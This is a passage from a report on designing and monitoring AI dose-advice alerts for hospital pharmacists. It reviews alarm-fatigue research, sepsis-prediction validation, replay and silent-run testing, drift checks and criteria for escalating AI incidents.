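These cues worked better than displaying the AI's own confidence did in the pill-bottle trial, perhaps because the ratings came from other models. But the doctors saw all the cues together, so it isn't clear which ones helped, and the result comes from a preprint. In addition, half of the recommendations in the study were wrong. If only 2% were, as in some of the hospital's examples, most of the red lights could be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

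LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American prescribers what they would want to see when an AI refers a case to them. If several treatments were reasonable and the evidence didn't favour one, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options, and 15% wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. If the AI had data on too few similar patients, about 47% wanted no recommendation and 37% still wanted the options.

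The survey measured preferences, and people don't always perform best with the display they prefer. It also concerned AI that prescribes without a doctor's approval, and most respondents came from one hospital system. Still, their answers make sense given why the AI is uncertain. The options are informative when a case is ambiguous, but when a case is unfamiliar they are guesses, and listing three may only make them seem more carefully considered than they are.

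Survey respondents also said who should set the confidence threshold at which an AI hands over a case. No single answer won a majority, but about 60% chose a regulator, independent clinical board or mixed panel, and only 5% chose AI companies. A hospital that keeps its supplier's default threshold is in effect leaving the decision to an AI company, the group prescribers trust least to make it.

For the dose-advice system, the reason for the alert could determine what appears on the screen.

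| Reason for the alert | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|
| The dose breaks a rule, as with daily methotrexate | The AI's dose, with the rule it breaks |
| A result is missing, as with digoxin | The AI's dose, with a note of the old result behind it |
| The case is ambiguous, as with warfarin | Two or three plausible doses, with the evidence for each |
| The patient is unfamiliar, as with a premature baby | The patient's data and a neonatal reference, with no AI dose |

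The methotrexate dose has to stay visible because it is the mistake the pharmacist needs to correct. Conformal prediction can supply the list for warfarin. The last row depends on a detector that recognises unfamiliar patients. If the detector fails to flag the baby, the AI's dose will appear as usual.

If the hospital is unsure whether to hide the AI's dose, it could ask the pharmacist to enter one first and then show the AI's. If the two doses agree, the pharmacist has some independent support for the dose, and if they differ, the pharmacist has a specific disagreement to resolve. This takes longer than checking a number already on the screen, so the hospital would have time for it only for a few high-risk doses a day.

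## Preventing alarm fatigue

A clear, well-timed alert still fails if the pharmacist has stopped reading alerts. Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response when alerts come too often or too many are false or trivial. People may stop responding because they are tired, because most alerts are false, because the same signal keeps repeating, or because they have no time. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a second pharmacist helps when time is short but does not make the alerts more accurate.

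Much of the research doesn't separate these causes. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Most of the studies that measured it used questionnaires, and only two used laboratory experiments. Questionnaires measure how worn down nurses feel, but nurses who are tired of alarms may still respond to all of them.

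### Why people stop responding

People tend to ignore a system that has often been wrong. This is called the cry-wolf effect, a term associated with work by Breznitz in 1984. Bliss studied it in his 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, and in 1995 he and two colleagues published a test with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. Only about one in ten responded to all of the alarms or none. In another 1995 study, by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were.

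*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises those results and extends them to much less reliable alarms. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, and participants knew their group's figure.

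By the second half of the session, participants in the 10% group were answering about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups were answering almost all of them. But individuals varied widely. Of the 35 participants for whom at least half of the alarms were false, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was often sensible. Participants gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so when nine alarms in ten were false, they scored highest by ignoring them all. This also left them more time for ordering supplies. The stakes are different in a hospital, where if preventing one error is worth 20 reviews and the catch rate is 60%, alerts are worth reviewing under the earlier rule even when only 10% of them are correct.

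The students in the first experiment also could not check whether an alarm was true. When students in a second experiment could look at the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. The same was true in a third experiment, where checking took more effort, but in a fourth, the workload from other tasks made a difference. This is a good reason to put the old kidney result inside the digoxin alert, where a busy pharmacist can check it at a glance.

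The effect of repetition is harder to separate from that of falsity, because the alerts that repeat most often are usually false as well. In the experiment reported in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers separated the two by playing eight alarm calls to wild Australian magpies, either with a snake present or without one. Without a snake, the share of time that the birds spent on the lookout fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the last. With a snake, it fell from 72% to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance. So eight repetitions weren't enough to make the birds stop responding when the threat was real. This may not carry over to pharmacists, who get far more than eight alerts, but it is a reason not to blame repetition alone.

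The evidence on how repetition affects people is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication safety, cites a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. But nurses with more alerts may also have had more false ones and less time for each, so the comparison can't show whether repetition, false alerts or lack of time made the difference.

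Lack of time has clearer effects. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. In the two larger departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm milder ones. When the load rose by 100 alarms an hour, the median rose by less than a second for the most severe alarms but by about 21 seconds for milder ones.

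That looks more like staff prioritizing under pressure than ignoring alarms. But the time to confirm an alarm only measures how quickly somebody pressed a button. Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were true or what staff did for the patient afterwards.

### Acting on an alert and trusting its absence

Researchers distinguish between a supervisor's compliance, which means acting on an alert when one appears, and reliance, which means assuming that all is well when none does. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed errors should reduce only reliance. For example, if a system that checks drug doses has never raised a false alarm but has missed several wrong doses, the pharmacist should still act on each alert but also check the doses that raised none.

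*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no help. A second had a perfect automatic alert, a third had one that caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

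The missed failures affected only reliance, as the theory predicts. Participants whose system missed failures watched the gauge more closely, but they responded to alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect system (0.41 seconds). Participants whose system raised false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert. That was slower than participants with no alerts, who noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds.

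The false alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. That system never missed a failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge whenever no alert sounded. Yet they did worse at the joystick task even then, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people lose confidence in the whole system. Each group had only about eight people, but Manzey and colleagues list several later studies with similar results, including Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*.

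If false alarms made a pharmacist check more of the doses that raised no alert, the extra checking would be less useful than it might seem. The pharmacist would be spending time on the safest doses because the system had been wrong about others.

Missed errors probably reduce reliance less in a hospital than in the laboratory. In the joystick experiment, the screen flashed red after every wrong response, so participants soon learned about the failures they had missed. The pharmacist seldom learns of a missed error. Even a pharmacist who knew the true figures would have little reason to doubt a dose that raised no alert. In the earlier example with 135 alerts a day, only 10 of the 865 doses without an alert are wrong. A poor detector could therefore lead a pharmacist to dismiss its alerts while still trusting the doses it doesn't flag.

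### Evidence from hospitals and security centres

Intensive care units have some of the highest alarm rates anywhere. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days at five American units. Each bed had about 187 audible alarms a day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, 89% were false.

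In the Swedish emergency departments, about 340,000 of the 396,011 alarms were technical, meaning that the monitor couldn't get a reading, often because of a loose sensor. A technical alarm can be accurate without indicating whether the patient is ill.

Doctors dismiss most medication alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which they overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%.

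The best-known AI system with this problem is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold it to hundreds of hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a cut-off score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%.

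Even the correct alerts often came too late to help. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays it flagged. Wong and colleagues tested the model's predictions but not doctors' responses, so their study shows that the model was likely to cause fatigue but not whether it did.

According to the health news outlet STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Newer systems from other developers have had better results. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied one called COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to recognise unfamiliar patients, and makes no prediction for them. After the departments introduced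 it, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The study was a non-randomised before-and-after comparison of 6,217 patients, so other changes in care may explain part of the improvement.

Security operations centres face an even lower base rate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks. An analyst who investigated 100 randomly chosen alerts a day would find a real one about every 100 days. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for the highest severity, or trusting the software's severity score. An attacker who knows this can try to trigger only the kinds of alert that analysts ignore.

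AI could in principle sort these alerts before analysts see them. But Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 main studies, and only a few tested a system in a working centre. Most used public datasets or simulations, which can't show how analysts will respond after six months with the system.

### Whether high override rates prove fatigue

Supervisors should override false alarms, so an override rate of 87% doesn't by itself show alarm fatigue. Suppose the pharmacists at each of two hospitals overrode 90 of 100 dose alerts. At the first hospital, only 10 alerts were correct, and the pharmacists acted on all 10. At the second, 40 were correct, and the pharmacists acted on only 10 of them. The first hospital has attentive pharmacists but a bad alert system. At the second, pharmacists let 30 wrong doses through, possibly because of fatigue.

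Faulty alerts account for some overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. It fired if doctors opened that part of the record before pharmacists had finished their part of the work, so doctors could do little except dismiss it.

Clinicians may also override an alert because they have chosen another response. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analysed 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 60% of them, but in 88% of those overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Repeating a high reading is reasonable. However, clinicians had to choose a reason from a list, and some may have clicked the first plausible one.

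Details about the patient can help to show whether clinicians override an alert out of judgment or habit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers such as ibuprofen, for patients who clear these drugs slowly because of their genes. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of the steady rise that growing fatigue would produce.

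The published counts also show that clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients with an earlier prescription for one of these painkillers, compared with 4% for everyone else. Clinicians probably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. That reasoning may be wrong for some patients, but it isn't inattention. Habit could still explain part of the difference, because the same alert is more likely to have appeared before for a patient with an earlier prescription.

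Bad alerts can also cause fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. To tell whether overrides come from bad alerts or from fatigue, the hospital has to review a sample of them and judge whether each was justified, as the panel of doctors did in the trial of AI Consult.

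### How more alerts can catch fewer errors

The earlier hospital calculations assumed that the pharmacist catches 60% of wrong doses however many alerts arrive. On that assumption, more alerts are better as long as there is time to review them. The pharmacist would correct 24 errors if sent 135 alerts containing 40 errors, but only 15 if sent 50 alerts containing 25 errors.

Now suppose that the catch rate falls as alerts become more frequent and less precise. The table uses invented catch rates for a day with 50 wrong doses.

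| Alerts | Errors among them | Precision | Catch rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 95% | 13.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 90% | 22.5 |
| 80 | 32 | 40% | 72% | 23.0 |
| 135 | 40 | 30% | 40% | 16.0 |

Going from 50 alerts to 135 adds 15 errors to the pharmacist's list, of which the pharmacist corrects 6. But the pharmacist now catches only 10 of the original 25 errors, down from 22.5. Overall, the pharmacist reviews 85 more alerts and corrects 6.5 fewer errors.

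With only 20 alerts, the pharmacist reads nearly every one carefully but never sees most of the errors. The pharmacist corrects the most errors with 80 alerts, but only about half an error a day more than with 50. If an uncorrected error is as bad as 20 extra reviews, that gain is worth 11 reviews but requires 30 more, so the hospital should choose 50.

Which setting corrects more errors depends on how steeply the catch rate falls as alerts increase. If pharmacists could keep it above 56% with 135 alerts, that setting would correct more errors than 50 alerts at 90%. The laboratory experiments show that people respond less when a smaller share of alarms is true, but they tested students in a simulated plant, so a hospital can't use them to predict its own pharmacists' catch rate at 135 alerts a day.

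### Remedies and their risks

The safest remedy is to fix whatever causes the false alarms. Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which hospitals adjusted alarm limits and prepared patients' skin so that the electrodes worked properly, which cut heart-monitor alarms by 9% to 50%. Better electrode contact removes false alarms without hiding any true ones. The equivalent in the pharmacy is to make sure that laboratory results reach the AI on time. Most other remedies withhold some alerts, including true ones.

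**Removing alerts that nobody acts on.** *Using shared clinical decision support* describes an academic medical centre whose new system raised an average of 48 alerts per admission. A review found that 92% were clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them. That would leave about 12 alerts per admission. About 4 of the original 48 mattered, so if the redesign kept all 4, the share of alerts that mattered rose from 8% to about a third. But staff would probably have welcomed the change just as much if it had dropped one of the 4, so their acceptance is weak evidence that it kept them all.

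An alert can look useless because the problem it detects is rare. If none of 300 alerts of one type has been correct, the real share of correct alerts could still be as high as 1%. Suppose an alert fires 1,000 times a year and is right twice. Reviewing all 1,000 alerts with a catch rate of 60% would correct 1.2 errors. The alert is worth keeping if an error is at least as bad as about 830 reviews, which was true for methotrexate in the earlier table but not for warfarin. Before removing the alert, the hospital should try to narrow the condition that triggers it.

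Some systems learn which alerts each clinician dismisses and stop showing them. This is risky because a dismissed alert may still have been correct. If a tired pharmacist dismisses correct alerts about digoxin, the system will learn to hide them, and the pharmacist will have no further chance to notice the error of dismissing them.

If a rule and a learned detector both flag the same dose, the pharmacist needs one alert that gives both reasons. But merging alerts can make two separate problems look like one. For example, a digoxin order might be missing a kidney result and also have a dose meant for another patient. If the merged alert shows only the missing result, the pharmacist may order the test and approve the dose when the result is normal.

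Dividing alerts into tiers by severity helps staff put the most important ones first when they are busy, as the Swedish departments seem to have done. But a true alert in the lowest tier may wait a long time. In those departments, a quarter of the milder alarms waited at least 878 seconds (almost 15 minutes). Some hospitals also require staff to give a written reason for overriding a severe alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* reports that tiers, required reasons and software that learns which alerts to suppress have each proved feasible, but only in single-site studies.

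**Delays.** A short delay can prevent an alert about a problem that is about to resolve itself. If a kidney result is due at 4 pm, the system can wait until then before reporting it missing. But the delay leaves less time to respond. If a dose that depends on the result is due at 6 pm and takes an hour to change, the system can wait until 4 pm but not until 5:30.

**Limits fitted to the patient or site.** A patient with chronic lung disease may normally have an oxygen level that would be worrying in anyone else, so a standard limit produces constant false alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a study in which nurses' alarm fatigue and the number of false alarms both fell after training that included setting limits for individual patients. According to the review, nurses often keep the default limits, and staff in the Swedish departments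 also said they rarely adjusted them.

A fitted limit can become dangerous when circumstances change. If a nurse widens the limit for one patient and it stays in place for the next patient in that bed, the monitor may stay silent during a real emergency. Hospitals should make every personal limit expire when the patient leaves. An AI threshold fitted to one ward has the same weakness if the ward begins to treat different kinds of patients.

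When alerts exceed a hospital's budgeted rate, it is safer for the system to keep showing every critical alert while managers bring in another pharmacist or look for a common cause. A strict cap would hide alerts on the days when the most doses were wrong.

Hospitals usually introduce several of these remedies together, which makes it hard to tell what worked. Two reviews reach somewhat different conclusions about intensive care. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) associates combined programmes with fewer unnecessary alarms and safer monitoring. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found that benefits varied, effects on safety were uncertain, and nobody had shown combined programmes to be better than single measures.

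The more cautious conclusion seems right for now. Ong and colleagues included only 13 publications, several of them about noise in general, but they took care not to count the same evidence twice. They also describe a German programme in which noise fell modestly at first and the benefit later faded. Finding out whether a change leads staff to miss fewer emergencies, or more, takes far more patients than comparing the number of alarms before and after it, because missed emergencies are rare.

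### Early signs that people have stopped responding

The hospital's software already records when each alert appears, when the pharmacist closes it and what they do. The hospital can use those records to find a problem before a patient comes to harm. The examples in the table are invented.

| Sign | Example | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster dismissals | The median time before an override falls from 40 seconds to 6 | The pharmacist has learned to recognise a common false alarm |
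| Rising overrides | Overrides rise from 50% to 80% in three months | A new version of the model raises more false alarms |
| Uniform responses | The pharmacist gives the same reason for every override, whatever the drug | The list of reasons has only one that fits |
| Backlog | Twenty alerts a day pass their time limit unopened | A colleague is ill, or the ward has more patients |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Six seconds may be enough for a pharmacist who has just dealt with the same patient, but not for one who needs to open the kidney results. Fatigue becomes a more likely explanation if staff dismiss alerts faster and override them more often, for critical alerts as well as minor ones. The Swedish staff confirmed severe alarms twelve times as fast as milder ones, and it would be worrying if such a gap disappeared because staff were taking longer to confirm the severe ones.

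Ndichu and colleagues propose that security centres track the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless events that analysts label as attacks, and how much analysts' accuracy falls during a shift. The last measure would also suit the pharmacy. If the catch rate falls from 80% at 9 am to 50% at 4 pm, with similar alerts at both times, the alerts are probably not the problem.

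A control room could perhaps use such records to predict a failed response while there is still time to help. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) explored this with 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each participant faced three faults, one of which caused an alarm flood. The first group, of 23 people, had a basic alarm system. The second had a rationalised one, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI assistant as well.

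The researchers wanted measures that a real plant could collect without attaching eye trackers or brain sensors to its operators. They used the simulator's logs to measure how long participants took to react and to complete their response, how many procedures and process screens they opened, and how many alarms they silenced or acknowledged. They chose the most informative measures using logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from several measures. They then built a Bayesian network, a model of how the measures depend on one another, which can still make a prediction when some data are missing.

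Amazu and colleagues report that some of the measures helped predict whether participants would respond correctly, but not all of them would work as an early warning. In one scenario, the response time runs until the participant's last adjustment to a valve, so it is known only after the response is over. The time to the first action is available sooner. The participants were mostly students dealing with a few short emergencies, not experienced operators worn down by months of false alarms, so the study is better evidence about how people handle emergencies than about alarm fatigue.

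A hospital could similarly record whether the pharmacist opens the kidney results before approving a flagged digoxin dose. But if managers used that record to judge individual pharmacists, some would soon start opening the results without reading them.

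## Testing the alerts and monitoring them in service

A supplier's test results can't show a hospital how many alerts its own pharmacists will get, or how many wrong doses they will correct. The hospital can replay old orders, run the system silently and plant errors to learn much of this before any alert affects a patient. It can then start using the alerts on a small scale.

### Replay and silent running

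In a replay, the hospital runs the AI and its alerts on old orders for which it already knows the right dose. The hospital can try twenty thresholds in an afternoon and count the alerts each one produces in the busiest hour. The Michigan study that found how many sepsis cases Epic's model missed was a test of this kind.

A replay must use only the information the system would have had at the time. If a kidney result arrived at 4 pm, the replay of a 3 pm order has to run without it. The hospital should also leave out any orders the developers used for training, because the model may do unusually well on them.

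Knowing which doses were right is harder, because old records show only the errors someone noticed. Suppose the AI's recommendations follow the pattern of the anticoagulant orders, with errors in 1.1% of cases according to routine records but in 2.6% when pharmacists check every one. A replay of 20,000 would show 220 errors when there are 520. If the system flags 176 of the 220, it appears to catch 80%. If it flags only 150 of the other 300, it actually catches 326 of 520, or 63%. The replay would also count those 150 correct alerts as false alarms. The hospital can reduce this problem by asking two pharmacists to work out the right dose for a random sample of the old orders.

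The next test is silent running, in which the AI works on live orders for a few weeks but ward and pharmacy staff don't see its alerts. This tests the live data connections, which a replay of archived orders may skip. It could reveal a fault like the outdated laboratory results in the anticoagulant pilot before the fault wastes anyone's time. It also shows what happens when the laboratory connection fails or every ward sends its orders at 9 am.

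Silent running can also provide a comparison group. At Penda, this group made it much easier to see that the pop-ups had little effect at first.

Silent running raises an ethical problem because the system may detect a tenfold morphine dose without alerting the staff. A pharmacist who isn't part of the test should see the critical alerts and be able to stop the dose. Very rare errors need a separate test. If a doctor mistakenly orders daily methotrexate for arthritis only about once a year, a month of silent running will probably not include a case, so a tester should enter an invented order and check that the alert appears.

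### Planted errors

Neither test involves a pharmacist's response, so neither can measure the catch rate. To measure it, the hospital has to plant known errors. It can use a practice queue, or put invented patients in the live queue and program the software never to release their doses. Pharmacists should know about these tests, but not which patients are invented.

Suppose the pharmacists correct 30 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. If an uncorrected error is as bad as 20 reviews, the rule for setting thresholds gives a threshold of about 89% for a catch rate of 46% and about 93% for a catch rate of 72%. With 200 planted errors and the same 60% catch rate, the plausible range for the true rate narrows to between 53% and 67%.

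The mix of cases matters as much as their number. Errors were far more common in the pill-bottle and ChatGPT trials than they usually are in practice, and people who see errors that often may look harder for them. If the hospital expects 30% of its alerts to be correct, it should mix the 50 planted errors with about 117 false alarms, for a total of roughly 17 hours of review.

The hospital should also plant some errors among the doses that raise no alert. If pharmacists who sign off those doses in a batch catch only 1 in 20 of the planted errors, their sign-off offers almost no protection against errors the system misses.

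An invented mistake may be more obvious than a real one, so it is better to plant mistakes from the hospital's own records. A catch rate measured in the week before launch is also a poor guide to the rate after six months of false alarms, so the hospital would need to keep planting a few errors every week.

### A staged start

The hospital can then switch on the alerts one ward at a time and keep its old checks until it has evidence that the alerts work. If four wards start a month apart, in random order, only two will have the alerts in the second month. The hospital can compare those two with the others over the same weeks, which helps to separate the effect of the alerts from that of a flu outbreak or a new group of junior doctors.

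Some problems, like the slow responses at Penda, appear only as use grows. Before expanding use, the hospital should decide which events would halt the expansion, such as a critical alert passing its time limit unopened. If it waits until a problem occurs, it will be tempted to explain the problem away.

Testing the alerts on a few wards is unlikely to show whether patients benefit, since even the randomised trial of AI Consult found no measurable reduction in treatment failure.

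### The routine report

A hospital, like a process plant, has to keep monitoring its alerts after launch, and it could start with a monthly report. The invented figures below are for 135 alerts a day, shared by two pharmacists who each work eight hours.

| Measure | Formula | Warning sign | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per pharmacist per hour | Alerts ÷ total hours the pharmacists worked | Rises from 8 to 16 | A failed data connection or a new model version |
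| Precision | Correct alerts ÷ all alerts, in a sample that a second pharmacist checks | Falls from 30% to 15% | A rule that fires too often, or a better model that makes fewer errors |
| Missed errors per day | (Errors ÷ cases, in a random sample without alerts) × daily cases without alerts | Rises from 10 to 20 | Patients unlike those in the training records |
| Response time | Time closed − time shown, as a median and for the slowest tenth | The slowest tenth pass their time limit | Too few pharmacists at busy hours |
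| Overrides | Overrides ÷ alerts, in total and for each reason | "Already dealt with" doubles | An alert that repeats after someone has acted on it |
| Backlog | Number of alerts open past their time limit at the end of a shift | Grows three days in a row | More alerts than time to review them |
| Results by patient group or site | Each measure above, calculated separately | The kidney unit has six times the rate of missed errors | A threshold based mostly on other patients |

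The hospital needs the second pharmacist's review to measure precision. If it counted every override as a false alarm, it would mistake correct alerts that the first pharmacist overrode because of fatigue for faults in the system, and it might remove good alerts. The second review also shows how many of the correct alerts the first pharmacist acted on. The hospital can compare this catch rate for real errors with the catch rate for planted errors.

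Supervisors can respond too quickly as well as too slowly, and a sharp fall in their median response time is an early sign of fatigue. The average number of alerts per hour should be reported with the number in the busiest hour, because a quiet night can bring down the average even when supervisors receive too many alerts at 9 am.

Reading one measure without the others is risky. Suppose the number of alerts falls from 135 a day to 70. If missed errors have also fallen, the model has probably improved. If they have risen from 10 to 25, the model has probably become overconfident, though the pharmacists may welcome having fewer alerts.

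### Estimating the errors that raised no alert

To estimate missed errors, the hospital has to check some of the cases that raised no alert. With 135 alerts among the day's 1,000 recommendations, there are 865 of these. Over a month or more, the hospital picks 1,000 of the cases without an alert at random, and a pharmacist who didn't approve the dose works out the right one without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 doses turn out to be wrong:

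missed errors per day = 865 × (12 ÷ 1,000) = about 10

Twelve is a small number, so the estimate is rough. The true error rate among these cases could plausibly be from 0.6% to 2.1%, or 5 to 18 missed errors a day. If the system also raises 40 correct alerts a day, it probably catches 69% to 88% of all wrong doses.

At six minutes a case, checking 1,000 cases takes 100 hours. Checking 4,000 would narrow the range to between about 8 and 14 missed errors a day, but it would take 400 hours. Most hospitals would probably do better to check 1,000 cases a quarter, which takes about an hour and a half each working day, and watch for large changes.

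The checkers' own mistakes matter because real errors are rare. If a checker wrongly rejects one sound dose in 200, about 5 of the 12 apparent errors are actually sound doses. A second pharmacist should therefore review every dose that the first one rejects. Errors that the checker misses make the estimate too low. If the checker finds only 80% of them, the real figure is about 13 a day rather than 10.

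A simple random sample may also include too few patients from a small group. If only 10 of the 1,000 are kidney patients and none of their doses is wrong, the error rate for kidney patients could still be as high as 26%. The hospital can sample that group more heavily if it weights the results afterwards. For example, if 65 of the 865 cases are kidney patients, the hospital could check 500 cases from the kidney unit and 500 from other wards over several weeks.

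| Group | Cases without an alert each day | Errors in 500 checked cases | Missed errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney unit | 65 | 25 (5%) | 3.3 |
| Other wards | 800 | 4 (0.8%) | 6.4 |
| Total | 865 | | 9.7 |

Without the weighting, 29 errors in 1,000 cases would suggest 25 missed errors a day, far more than there are.

The sample of doses the hospital checks has to include some of those the model is most confident about. Checking only doses just above the confidence threshold would save time but miss the errors the model makes with high confidence. The hospital can still check doses near the threshold more often, since errors should be most common there.

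### Drift and new versions

Drift is a change in the patients, medical practice or the data that makes a model's scores less reliable than they were in testing. Opening a kidney ward changes which patients the hospital treats. A new guideline that halves a starting dose changes practice, and the model will keep recommending the old dose with high confidence scores. The data change if the laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, in a different unit, which can make the number for the same patient 88 times as large.

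LaRocco and colleagues argue that US regulation is poorly suited to this problem. Developers report a model's overall accuracy at release, so the official record shows how the model performed in validation, not how it behaves now. Their paper is about autonomous prescribing, but the record would be just as out of date for a system that only advises.

They also recommend tracking the two kinds of uncertainty separately. If the hospital's system reports only one combined figure, a rise could mean that the model is being used on unfamiliar kinds of patients or that more cases are truly ambiguous. The model needs new data in the first case but may be working as well as ever in the second.

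The hospital can watch for some kinds of drift without checking any doses, by counting missing results, unfamiliar patients and alerts of each type every day. If alerts average 135 a day, chance alone would put the daily count between about 112 and 158 on 19 days in 20, so a week averaging 170 a day needs an explanation. Real orders vary more because weekends and weekdays differ, so the hospital should compare Mondays with Mondays. Only the sample of checked doses can reveal the outdated guideline, because the patients and scores look the same as before and these counts don't change.

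A new model version, a new prompt (the written instructions that a language model receives with each case) or a new data source is a more abrupt change. Any of them can alter the scores while the threshold stays the same. To check for this, the hospital can keep a reference set of recent orders with known correct doses and run the system on it before and after the change. Here are invented results for 2,000 orders, with the same threshold.

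| | Wrong doses | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| New version | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The new version makes 40% fewer errors, but more of its wrong doses get through without an alert because it is more confident when it is wrong. The difference of 10 could be due to chance. Even so, before switching to the new version, the hospital should recalibrate the scores, choose a new threshold and run the new version silently beside the old one. It should keep the old version available in case something goes wrong.

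The hospital can reuse the correct doses in the reference set to test each new version, but it needs a new list of errors each time because versions make different errors. The set also becomes outdated, so the hospital should replace some of the orders every few months.

Testing and monitoring don't work if the supplier updates the model without notice. The hospital's contract should require advance warning, and the log should record the version of the model, the prompt and the threshold that produced each alert. Fixed rules need the same precautions, since a change to a drug list stopped the alert about smokers from appearing for some patients.

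### Harm that no single case reveals

A hospital's alert register assesses one order at a time. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined a similar design for deciding which AI incidents are serious enough for governments to handle together. Their results don't come from workplace alerts, but the weaknesses they found could easily affect a hospital.

The eight criteria for escalating an incident are based on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as public health and finance. They cover whether AI helped to cause the incident, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it was a near miss. When applied to ten incidents, most of them documented real events, the criteria would have led to escalation in five cases, a lower-level alert in two and no international response in three.

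The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that accumulates. In one incident, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score only 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, below the 4 required for escalation. The incident qualified only because one criterion groups events with a shared cause and judges them together. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's law on frontier AI has no such provision, and the EU AI Act mentions harm at scale but gives no workable test for it.

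Grouping left some problems unsolved. The paper reports that the deepfakes and a case of psychological harm from chatbots were both escalated because of their severity, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. These statements are hard to reconcile. The second suggests that the scale needs revision, since it has no way to combine moderate harms of different kinds.

Continuous harm is also hard to alert on because it has no beginning or end. A rule that fires whenever chatbots are harming some users somewhere will fire permanently and people will ignore it, while one that requires a distinct event will never fire. Gomez and colleagues instead propose limits on rates, which they call tolerance-based monitoring. Banks already accept that some fraud will happen and escalate when losses exceed a set level. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual change in how often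 harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. Gomez and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, which they say needs agreed categories of harm and enough data to establish what is normal.

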